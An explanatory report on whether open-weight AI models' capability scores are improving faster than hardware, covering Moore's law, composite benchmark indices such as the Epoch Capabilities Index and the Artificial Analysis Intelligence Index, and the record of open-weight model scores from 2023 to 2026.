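# How fast open-weight AI models are improving, and whether they outpace hardware

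## What open-weight models, capability indices and hardware trends are

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Examples include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, the DeepSeek models and OpenAI's gpt-oss. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, is available only through its developer's own service or chosen partners. People often compare the growth in open-weight models' test scores with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reports that the models' scores are doubling every 10.7 months, more than twice the pace of Moore's law. However, test scores and transistor counts are different kinds of quantity.

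### Models, parameters and tokens

Language models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The weights are the numbers that set those strengths, and they make up nearly all of a model's parameters. Training finds good values for them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, a developer feeds the network a very large amount of data for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer refines the result with further examples and with rewards for good answers. Building a leading system from scratch this way costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Inference means running the finished model, which happens each time someone uses it.

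A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one, and the cycle repeats. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, so each answer takes more tokens and more computing.

A machine running a model must hold all the model's parameters in memory, and for every new token its chip must read the parameters that token uses. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 140 gigabytes, more than the 128 gigabytes of memory in the largest MacBook Pro of May 2026. Rounding the parameters to about four bits each, which engineers call quantization, shrinks the model to roughly 40 gigabytes, so it fits easily. Quantization usually reduces accuracy slightly.

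*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose developer provides the complete weights, the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), a full account of the architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input and see the probabilities it calculates. The definition doesn't require training data or training code, which is why Bengio and colleagues prefer "open-weight" to "open source" for most public releases. Llama, for example, comes with inference code but no training code, and has a restrictive licence. Under the 2026 paper's stricter definition, a closed model is a hidden procedure that takes in text and returns text, and it may contain several models and extra processing steps. A closed model's test score may therefore belong to a whole system, which makes comparisons with a single set of downloaded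 weights somewhat inexact.

### Why the pace of open models matters

Releasing weights is irreversible. Hosting sites can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues acknowledge stops many casual misusers, but a determined person can still find a copy stored or uploaded elsewhere. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, improve safeguards as weaknesses appear, ban users, or withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that releasing the weights permanently ends all of these options. Users can also train an open-weight model a little further to remove its built-in safeguards.

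Much of the value of open weights comes from the same loss of control. A hospital can run a model without sending patient data to anyone, a small team can adapt one to a language that large companies neglect, and a researcher can rely on a version that nobody can switch off.

For any worrying capability, forecasters need to know when it will first appear in open-weight models and when the hardware needed to run it will become common. If a model needs a rack of data-centre chips, at least a chip seller or a cloud company could notice who is using it, which isn't the case if it runs on a laptop. AISI treats the time between a closed model reaching a capability and an open one reaching it as preparation time for defenders. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists some of the work that would have to be done in that time, including testing for worst-case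 misuse before release and developing tools to trace harmful models once they circulate.

### Benchmarks and composite indices

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Once the best models all score near the top, the benchmark no longer shows which is better, and researchers call it saturated.

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) quantify this by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the statistical error expected in that gap. If the result is *R*, their saturation index is exp(−*R*²), which is close to 1 when the gap is small relative to the error and close to 0 when it is large. If the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 88% on a test of 10,000 questions, Akhtar and colleagues count the questions as 100, the square root, so that a few very large tests do not dominate the analysis. The expected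 error is then about 4.4 percentage points, *R* is 0.45, and the index is 0.82, which they class as high saturation. Counting all 10,000 questions would reduce the expected error to 0.44 points and the index to practically zero.

By their measure, 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks are saturated, and older benchmarks are saturated more often. The worked example suggests that "nearly half" is a rough figure, as does their sensitivity check, in which only 18% of the benchmarks stay in the same saturation band when questions are given full weight. But the ranking of benchmarks from least to most saturated hardly changes (a correlation of 0.92). They also distinguish saturation from stagnation, in which the top models score close together but well below the highest score anyone could expect. A new kind of model may spread those scores out again.

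*Interpreting ECI*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, says a benchmark usually stays useful for one to three years. This makes it hard to measure a long trend with a single benchmark. Models from three years ago score close to zero on a test hard enough to separate this year's models, and nearly all current models get full marks on a test that suited the older ones.

The usual solution is a composite index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis publishes the Intelligence Index, a weighted average of benchmark results. The firm replaces tests from version to version, which can rebase the index, so that the same model receives a different score. According to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*, this happened twice in 2025, so a score quoted in 2024 is not comparable with one quoted in 2026. For the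 Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI draws on 41 benchmarks and works out their relative difficulty from the models that have taken more than one of them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), who developed the method, describe it in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* as stitching benchmarks together, so that two models can be compared even if they never took the same test.

Forecasters want such a number so that they can fit a trend to it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* says the index should reveal longer trends and changes in the pace of progress, and Ho and colleagues use the scale to forecast future capabilities and estimate how quickly algorithms improve. Unlike a transistor count, the score has no natural unit, so a model with twice the score does not obviously have twice as much of anything. Epoch AI calls an ECI value on its own "an abstract number",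 and publishes curves that convert it into expected scores on particular benchmarks.

### What Moore's law is about

In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, observed that putting more components on one piece of silicon makes each cheaper to manufacture, until defects ruin so many circuits that the cost per component rises again. In 1965, that cost was lowest in circuits with about 50 components. Moore estimated that this number had been doubling roughly every year and would reach 65,000 by 1975. He had little evidence for the trend, which the Computer History Museum's *1965* describes as a line through five points from 1959 to 1964.

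In 1975 Moore slowed his forecast to a doubling about every two years. The roboticist Rodney Brooks notes that Moore counted components of every kind, while later versions counted only transistors. In the modern version, given in Intel's *Press Kit*, the number of transistors on an integrated circuit doubles every two years with minimal rise in cost.

None of these versions is about speed. Mollick (2006) quotes a business journal's version, in which chip performance doubles every eighteen months, as typical of popular and technical writing. That figure comes from David House, an Intel executive who reasoned in the 1970s that transistors would become faster as well as more numerous. For some decades they did, because engineers could shrink transistors without raising the power used per unit of chip area. That stopped being possible in the mid-2000s, and transistor count has since been a poorer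 guide to how fast a chip runs. In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, Tuomi describes how writers extended a claim about manufacturing costs to processor performance, the economics of computing and even social development, often well beyond what Moore's assumptions could support.

Price-performance is the computing performance that a dollar buys, adjusted for inflation. It depends on transistor counts, but also on chip design and the seller's price. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* measures it directly for AI chips and finds that it has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023, close to Moore's pace.

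Memory has a separate trend from transistor counts, and it may matter most for running AI locally. Apple released three generations of its top laptop chip between November 2023 and March 2026. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* records that maximum memory stayed at 128 gigabytes, while memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can read that memory, rose from 400 to 614 gigabytes per second. For a model whose parameters take up 40 gigabytes and are all used for every token, this raises the theoretical maximum speed from 10 tokens per second to about 15, but it does not change which models fit in memory. How much the laptop line improved therefore depends on the measure, from nothing for memory capacity to about half for bandwidth.

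The article bases its comparison on a reading of Moore's law as "capability doubles every two years", which it describes as loose, and uses none of these quantities. Doubling every two years is a reasonable picture of rapid technical change in general, but a score that grows faster than that has not necessarily outpaced any actual hardware.

### Three meanings of "open models outrun hardware"

In the simplest sense, open-weight models outpace hardware if the same machine can run more capable models each year. To check this, one fixes a machine and a minimum acceptable speed, finds the best open-weight model that meets that speed on the machine at each date, and compares the models' scores on a single version of an index. Ideally, one tests the quantized copy that fits in memory, since the published score is normally for the full-precision model. This evidence is fairly easy to gather, and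 it shows what a user gains without buying anything, but not where the gain came from.

The claim that models outpace hardware might instead mean that the resources needed for a fixed score fall faster than hardware improves. Those resources can be measured in dollars, arithmetic operations, memory or energy, so both sides of the comparison are rates of change in the same kind of quantity. A falling price already includes the effect of better hardware, so that effect has to be divided out first. If the price of a given score falls to a quarter in a year while chips deliver 1.5 times the performance per dollar, dividing 4 by 1.5 leaves a factor of about 2.7 for better models, better software and thinner profit margins. That is more than 1.5, so the claim holds as long as thinner margins don't account for most of it. If the price only halves, the total fall is still faster than hardware's improvement,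 but the part that hardware doesn't explain is a factor of about 1.3, which is less than 1.5, so the claim fails.

The most ambitious meaning is a prediction that capability would keep rising at this pace if hardware stood still. Testing successive models on the same laptop cannot settle this, because developers trained those models on other hardware, which did change. Epoch AI describes AI progress as "dominated by scale" and estimates that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, through more chips, longer training runs and better chips. "Stood still" could mean that chips stopped improving, in which case developers could still buy more of them, or that the world's stock of chips stopped growing, in which case they could not all do so at once. Nobody has tested either case, so the evidence has to come from estimates of how much progress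 is due to computing and how much to algorithms, and of how far open developers rely on closed models, for instance through distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs.

Answering yes to one of these questions does not mean the answer to the others is yes. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, for example, is a mixture-of-experts model with 117 billion parameters that uses only 5.1 billion of them for each token. This greatly reduces the arithmetic per token, but all the parameters, about 63 gigabytes, still have to be in memory. Such a design can make a given score much cheaper to achieve in a data centre without helping someone with a 32-gigabyte laptop.

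A developer can instead improve a small model by training it for much longer, which raises the developer's computing bill without changing what hardware the user needs. Open developers appear to have done a good deal of this. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that training data per active parameter in open-weight language models has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. If longer training accounted for most of the gain, the same laptop would run better models every year, but the improvement would slow once developers could no longer add computing power to their training runs.

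## How a set of test scores becomes one index

Artificial Analysis calculates the Intelligence Index by averaging a model's test results. For the ECI, Epoch AI uses test results to estimate the model's general capability, which nobody can observe directly. An average is easy to check, but it is only meaningful for comparing models that took the same tests. Epoch AI's method can compare models across different tests and years, but it relies on assumptions about how capability translates into scores.

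### The Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 of the company's index, current since November 2026. This version combines nine evaluations in four categories, and each category counts for a quarter of the total.

| Category | Evaluation | Weight | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | 15% | Produce the files that a multi-week business project calls for |
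| | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Carry out workflows across simulated business apps |
| | GDP.pdf | 5% | Answer questions about long professional documents |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Change an open-source project well enough for its maintainers to accept the change |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Complete technical tasks through a command line |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 15% | Complete research tasks through a command line |
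| | CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | Solve 40 difficult physics problems |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 15% | Answer factual questions, or decline when unsure |
| | HLE-Diamond | 10% | Answer 1,000 very hard academic questions without tools |

Most of the nine tests produce a percentage, but they calculate it differently. The two Terminal-Bench tests use the share of tasks in which the model's work passes every check, averaged over three attempts. GDP.pdf has 1,275 grading criteria for 100 tasks, about 13 each, and an answer must meet all the criteria for its task to get any credit. FrontierCode gives partial credit unless the change fails a check that would stop a maintainer from accepting it. AA-Omniscience contributes two numbers to the index. Accuracy, the share of questions the model gets right, counts for 10% of the index. Another 5% is based on one minus the hallucination rate,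 which measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have declined. A model that declined all 3,000 questions would therefore still get 5 index points.

AA-Briefcase has no natural percentage, because much of its grading consists of comparisons. A language model acting as judge looks at two models' work on the same task and picks the better analysis or the better presentation. From many such verdicts Artificial Analysis fits an Elo rating. Chess federations use the same system, in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. On the usual scale, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. The firm also converts each model's results on pass-or-fail checks into artificial matches, so that one rating covers everything. It sets GPT-5.5, at medium reasoning effort, to 1,000 and turns every rating into a share between 0 and 1:

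share = (Elo − 500) / 2000

Ratings under 500 count as 0, ratings over 2,500 count as 1, and those in between scale linearly. GPT-5.5's rating of 1,000 becomes 0.25, which at a weight of 15% is worth 3.75 index points, and every further 100 rating points add 0.75. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) put GPT-6 Astra about 85 rating points above its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, a lead worth about 0.64 index points. The firm freezes a model's rating when the model joins the index, because each new model would otherwise slightly change the scores of all the others.

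The last step is a weighted average. Raschka (2026), in *AA Intelligence Index*, recorded Mistral Large 4's category scores on 2 November 2026 as 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general. With each category weighted at a quarter, the average is 26.05, and the official total is 26.0. Raschka warns that the match will not always be this close, because the Elo rating on a model's page can change after Artificial Analysis has fixed the one it uses in the total.

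### The ECI

Epoch AI borrows from item response theory, the statistics of exam scoring, in which one estimates the ability of the people taking an exam and the difficulty of its questions together. In the version that Ho and colleagues developed, AI models take the exam, and each benchmark as a whole plays the part of a question, with a score anywhere between 0 and 1. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

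performance = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, or ECI. *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale as capability, and *a* is the benchmark's slope, which determines how steeply the expected score rises with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. As capability rises past that level, the expected score climbs towards 100% along an S-shaped curve.

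Epoch AI illustrates the slope with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

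The first figure comes from subtracting 145.4 from 140, which gives −5.4, and multiplying by 0.08 to get −0.43. The exponential of 0.43 is 1.54, and 1 / (1 + 1.54) is 39%. ARC-AGI sharply separates models near its own level but quickly stops distinguishing between models further above or below it. WeirdML works over a much wider range, though it is worse at separating models of similar ability.

Under this formula, each additional ECI point multiplies a model's odds of success by exp(*a*), where the odds are the score divided by (100% − score). This factor is 1.08 on WeirdML and 1.23 on ARC-AGI.

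*C*, *D* and *a* are all unknown at the start, so Epoch AI's software estimates the values that together best fit the whole table of scores. It ignores release dates, developers and training compute. The estimates depend on each other, since a hard benchmark is one on which capable models do badly, and a capable model is one that does well on hard benchmarks. If enough models have been tested on the same benchmarks, the scores still determine everything except the position of zero and the size of the unit. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes.

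Epoch AI sets the scale by convention, fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. One ECI point is a twentieth of the estimated distance between those two models. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

### What goes into the estimate

The current fit covers 59 benchmarks and yields scores for 264 models, up from 39 benchmarks and 147 models in an early version. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* explains how the group prepares the data. Where guessing earns marks, the group rescales the scores so that guessing counts as zero. On a test with four options per question, for example, 62.5% becomes 50%. It also corrects for faulty questions. The first version of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, had errors in 43% of the problems in its three lower tiers,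 so a model could get at most 57%, and a score of 28.5% becomes 50%.

For each benchmark, Epoch AI keeps the model's best result across settings such as reasoning effort. The ECI is therefore closer to what a model can do with plenty of time than to what it does when it has to answer quickly, which matters for anyone running a model on slow hardware.

A model qualifies only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, but all its scores then count. The rule probably exists because the curve flattens near its ends. Its steepness at a score *p* is *a* × *p* × (1 − *p*), which is 0.25*a* at 50% and 0.0475*a* at 95%. The curve is about five times flatter at 95%, so the same error in the score there means a much larger error in capability. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates the effect with a simplified model of FrontierMath's hardest tier. A score of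 50% implies an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75, while 95% implies 176 ± 4. The post cautions readers not to take the exact curves seriously, but the ratio between the two margins roughly matches the formula.

Epoch AI published a Bayesian version of the statistical model on 4 November 2026, the most recent change to the method listed in *Our latest work*. A Bayesian fit starts from a wide range of possible values and weights each combination by how well it explains the data, so it produces a range of values rather than the single best set that an ordinary fit finds. Epoch AI's software normally draws 4,000 sets of values, each with a capability for every AI model. A model's ECI is the mean of its draws, and the published 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The two anchor models have no interval because they define the scale.

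*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) gives two reasons for the change: the uncertainty estimates are better justified, and users can compare models directly. With complete sets of draws, for example, they can count how often one model scores higher than another, which two separate error bars do not show.

The curve reaches 100% only at infinite capability, so any such method has trouble with perfect scores. Epoch AI therefore records them as 99.9%. Within two weeks of the change, Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objected that results depend on this choice. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, a score of 99.9% corresponds to a capability 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while a score of 99% corresponds to only 22 points above it. The effect should be much smaller for a model with many middling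 scores, because the real fit weighs all of a model's results together. Estimates for the newest models need the most caution, because those models have the most perfect scores on older tests.

### What happens when the tests change

Artificial Analysis has issued more than a dozen versions of its index since January 2024. One of them, version 2.1, lasted a single day in August 2025. The Hugging Face article on laptop models counts two changes of scale in 2025, which fits versions 2.0 and 3.0 but leaves out two smaller revisions between them. The main changes since then are these:

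| Version | Introduced | New or upgraded tests | Tests dropped or replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January 2026 | GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience, CritPt | MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench, AIME 2025 |
| 4.1 | June 2026 | GDPval-AA v2, Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking | IFBench, Terminal-Bench Hard, τ²-Bench Telecom |
| 4.2 and 4.3 | September 2026 | AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf, AutomationBench-AA, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | GPQA Diamond, Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking |
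| 5.0 | October 2026 | FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science, HLE-Diamond, CritPt v2 (hard subset), AA-Omniscience v1.1 | GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR, Humanity's Last Exam |

Version 5.0 came out nine months after version 4.0 and kept none of its ten tests in their original form. Artificial Analysis said it dropped two of them, IFBench and GPQA Diamond, because they were saturated. In version 4.2, it also doubled the weight of tests with private questions or answers to 40%, to make it harder for developers to cheat by training their models on the tests.

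Harder tests lower every score. Aigazine's *AI Model Index Shows Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Leading* reported that the two models tied for first on version 3.0 of the index with 73 points. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reported that top models scored 50 or below on version 4.0, which replaced it. The leaders' scores fell by at least 23 points in a few weeks, although their weights had not changed.

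The move from version 4.0 to 4.1 can be examined more closely because third parties copied the old leaderboard just before it. The older scores below come from MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), except Kimi K2.6's, which comes from lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (2026). Artificial Analysis (2026) published the newer scores on 16 June.

| Model | Weights | Version 4.0 | Version 4.1 | Change |
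|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | closed | 61.4 | 56 | −5 |
| GPT-5.5 | closed | 60.2 | 55 | −5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | closed | 57.2 | 46 | −11 |
| MiniMax M3 | open | 54.7 | 44 | −11 |
| Kimi K2.6 | open | 54 | 43 | −11 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | open | 53.8 | 42 | −12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | open | 51.5 | 44 | −8 |

No single factor converts the old scores into the new ones. Claude Opus 4.8's new score is 91% of its old one, while MiMo-V2.5-Pro's is 78%. DeepSeek V4 Pro moved from last among the four open-weight models to a tie for first. Claude Opus 4.8's lead over the best open-weight model in the table grew from about 7 points to 12. Someone who missed the version change could have mistaken this wider gap for a sudden setback for open models.

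Smaller revisions change scores less. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis released version 4.1.1, which replaced the language models that grade three of its tests and updated one test. Most models moved by less than a point, though Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Claude Opus 5 led at that point with 63. A plot of the published top scores from late 2025 to August 2026 would seem to show the best AI model getting worse, from 73 to 63.

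Running the old models on the new tests would solve this, but it costs money, and Artificial Analysis does it for only some of them. In early November 2026, just 15 of the 87 models in Raschka's architecture gallery that have a page on the firm's site had a version 5.0 total. Most models therefore lack a long trend on the current version.

Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* now plots progress over time, including the comparison of open and closed models, on a separate Progress Index. The firm describes this index as an item response theory estimate of general capability across its evaluations, which makes it closely related to the ECI. The firm still uses the weighted average to rank current models. Using separate measures for the two purposes seems sensible, but it means that a growth rate calculated from old Intelligence Index scores relies on a series the firm no longer uses for its own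 trend charts.

### Linking old tests to new ones

School examiners have long faced the same problem. The SAT, an American university entrance exam, has new questions at each sitting, yet universities compare applicants who sat it on different dates. In one standard method, examiners repeat a few questions whose difficulty they already know. Scores on those questions show how strong this year's candidates are compared with earlier ones, which lets examiners work out how hard the new questions are.

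With AI models, it is easier to keep the test takers fixed than the questions, because a benchmark can leak into training data, while a finished model's weights do not change. Open-weight models are especially suitable because anyone can run a 2023 model on a 2026 test, even after a company would have switched off a closed model of the same age.

Suppose an old test has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, and a model scores 73% on it. The ECI formula then gives the model a capability of 150. The same model scores 27% on a new test, also with a slope of 0.1, so the new test's difficulty must be 160. A second model, which never took the old test, scores 50% on the new one. Its capability is therefore 160, ten points above the first model's, even though its 50% is lower than the first model's 73% on the old test. In practice, the new test's slope is also unknown, so at least two models must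 take both tests, and many more are needed because real data are noisy.

An independent analyst tried this on Artificial Analysis' own results in 2026, using old leaderboards from the Internet Archive that span four versions of the index. The analyst set OpenAI's o1, as of its launch in December 2024, to 1,200 points and scored the other models relative to it. Adding new benchmarks didn't change the old scores, but only because the method freezes every score once published. Better evidence comes from measuring the same models again on a new set of tests. Their linked scores stayed within 1%, while the same change of version moved the published index by about 30% on average. The drawback of freezing scores is that early mistakes become permanent.

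Epoch AI instead recalculates everything whenever new results arrive, so a model's ECI can change without anyone testing it again. So far the shifts between ordinary updates look small. In two tables that Epoch AI published at different times, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has 125.69 points in one and 126.19 in the other, and GPT-4o has 128.38 and 128.80. The second table gives GPT-4 an uncertainty range of 120.8 to 130.1, so recalculation moved its score by far less than the margin of error.

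The reliability of a link depends on how many models connect the two sides and where they score. The older of those tables lists results on three mathematics tests: GSM8K (school-level word problems), a mock version of the AIME competition, and the much harder FrontierMath. Only five models have scores on both GSM8K and the mock AIME. All five got at least 82% on GSM8K and at most 7% on the mock AIME, near the ceiling of one test and the floor of the other, where scores are least informative. No model in the table has results on both GSM8K and FrontierMath. The connection between early open-weight models and recent ones therefore has to run through other benchmarks of intermediate difficulty.

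Two indexes can use the same formula and still end up on different scales if too few results connect their benchmarks. Anthropic keeps an in-house version of the Epoch AI index, with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with the published ECI.

Linking also assumes that old and new tests measure the same underlying ability, and that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve apart from its position and steepness. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes the second assumption. Benchmark designers aim their tests at the models of the day. If AI progress slowed while each new test covered a narrower range of ability, raw scores might rise just as they would under steady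 progress. The fitting procedure can distinguish the two cases only because it assumes the curves have a shared shape. Without that assumption, the essay argues, the data show the order of the models but not the distances between them.

The objection is logically correct, but it may matter less for the overall trend. The essay reports a correlation of about 0.97 between models' ECI scores and their simple ranks, and predicts that other curves would change the details more than the trend. It also notes that a high correlation with ranks does not prove that the distances between scores are right. Refitting the index with several different curves would test more directly which trends hold regardless of the curve.

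### What an index point means

A point on the Intelligence Index is one percentage point of a weighted average. Within one version, it is fair to say that one model leads another by 5 points, but it is harder to say how large an improvement that is. Suppose, for example, that a model meets each of the 13 criteria in a GDP.pdf task 90% of the time, independently of the others. It will then meet all 13 on 25% of the tasks. If it improves to 95% per criterion, its score rises to 51%. Halving the error rate per criterion roughly doubles the score, and neither figure is obviously the true size of the improvement.

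Ratios of scores can mislead because they depend on how many easy questions the test includes. CritPt v2 has 70 problems, and Artificial Analysis built a hard subset by removing 30 that seven leading models solved on every attempt. If two models both solve those 30, and solve 10 and 20 of the remaining 40, they score 57% and 71% on the full test, a ratio of 1.25. On the hard subset they score 25% and 50%, a ratio of 2. The same thing happened to real models in June 2026, when Claude Opus 4.8's score went from 1.12 to 1.27 times MiniMax M3's. Any claim that scores "double" within some number of months has the same problem.

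ECI points are better suited to subtraction. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This is true only to the extent that the assumed curve is correct. If a model family goes from 50% to 90% on a benchmark in one year and from 90% to 99% in the next, the second gain is 9% larger than the first under Epoch AI's logistic curve, but 18% smaller under the curve of the normal distribution, another standard choice in exam statistics. Whether progress on this test sped up or slowed down therefore can't be determined from the scores alone. The problem shrinks with many benchmarks of different difficulty, because a model near the top of one test is in the middle of another.

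The ECI's scale is linear, but the things people care about may not grow linearly with it. When the ECI came out, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon measured by METR, an AI evaluation group. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. At that rate, steady progress on the ECI would correspond to exponential growth in time horizons. The Effective Altruism Forum essay describes the two charts as essentially the same picture with a different vertical axis.

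Ratios of ECI scores have no meaning, because the scale's zero is arbitrary. GPT-5's score of 150 is 1.15 times Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130. If Epoch AI had put the same two models at 50 and 30, the ratio would be 1.67, but every predicted test score would be the same. An early version of the index gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7. Likewise, 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10, although the step from 10 to 20 is as large as the step from 20 to 30.

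One can still compare gaps between scores. The 24 points between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.2 are 1.2 times the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and that ratio stays the same if the scale's zero or unit changes. So it makes sense to ask whether the ECI is rising faster in one period than in another, but not how many months it takes to double.

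## How fast open-weight scores have risen since 2023

The open frontier is the highest score that any open-weight model has reached by a given date. On the ECI, it rose from about 114 in July 2023, when Meta released Llama 2-70B, to about 157 three years later, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3. That is between 14 and 15 points a year. The pace over shorter periods is much less certain because it depends heavily on the choice of first and last models.

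### The open record on the ECI

The scores below come from the data that Epoch AI used for an analysis on 1 September 2026. Those data don't say which models are open, but an Epoch AI table from May 2026 does for most of them. Between Llama 2-70B and Kimi K3, 23 open-weight models scored higher than every open-weight model before them. These are the main ones:

| Model | Developer | Date | ECI | 90% interval |
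|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-70B | Meta (US) | July 2023 | 113.6 | 106.0–117.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Mistral (France) | December 2023 | 118.0 | 110.8–120.7 |
| Llama 3-70B | Meta (US) | April 2024 | 122.6 | 117.3–125.6 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta (US) | July 2024 | 129.0 | 124.7–130.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek (China) | December 2024 | 133.1 | 128.6–135.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | January 2025 | 139.7 | 137.3–140.8 |
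| DeepSeek-R1 (updated) | DeepSeek (China) | May 2025 | 142.0 | 140.0–143.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | Alibaba (China) | July 2025 | 144.8 | 142.7–147.6 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot (China) | November 2025 | 146.1 | 143.6–147.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot (China) | January 2026 | 148.2 | 146.7–149.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot (China) | April 2026 | 151.0 | 149.4–152.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai (China) | June 2026 | 152.0 | 150.2–154.0 |
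| Kimi K3 | Moonshot (China) | July 2026 | 157.3 | 154.7–159.7 |

Chinese developers set 16 of the 23 records: six by DeepSeek, four by Moonshot, three by Alibaba, two by Z.ai and one by 01.AI. Meta set three, Mistral two, and Microsoft and Britain's Stability AI one each. Chinese developers have set all twelve records since Microsoft's Phi-4, which held the lead for two weeks in December 2024. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scored 140.7, about four points below the Qwen model that Alibaba had released eleven days earlier.

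Some of these records beat the previous one by too little to mean much. Kimi K2.6 scored 0.15 points higher than Z.ai's GLM-5.1, released two weeks earlier, but the interval around each score is about three points wide. Such small gaps leave the exact order of the Chinese models uncertain, though they don't affect the country pattern.

Kimi K3 was still the highest-scoring model known to be open in the September data. DeepSeek's August version of V4 Pro scored 155.2, which was within K3's interval. The data has no score for GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced on 14 August. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all of its gains come from post-training.

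### Working out the slope

The simplest way to calculate a growth rate is to divide the difference between two models' scores by the time between their releases. The scores Epoch AI published in May 2026 give 13.9 points a year from Llama 2-70B to DeepSeek-V3, and 14.1 from DeepSeek-V3 to Kimi K2.6. Open models seemed to be improving at about the same rate before and after the end of 2024.

The September scores give slightly different results, and other endpoints give very different ones:

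| From | To | Points gained | Years | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-70B | DeepSeek-V3 | 19.6 | 1.44 | 13.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2.6 | 17.9 | 1.31 | 13.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | GLM-5.2 | 18.9 | 1.47 | 12.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K3 | 24.2 | 1.55 | 15.6 |
| Llama 2-70B | DeepSeek-R1 | 26.2 | 1.51 | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Kimi K3 | 17.6 | 1.48 | 11.9 |
| Llama 2-70B | Kimi K3 | 43.8 | 3.00 | 14.6 |

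Progress speeds up from 13.5 to 15.6 points a year if the period is split at DeepSeek-V3, but slows from 17.3 to 11.9 if it is split at DeepSeek-R1, released 25 days later. R1, DeepSeek's first major reasoning model, scored 6.6 points above V3, so the result depends heavily on which period includes that jump.

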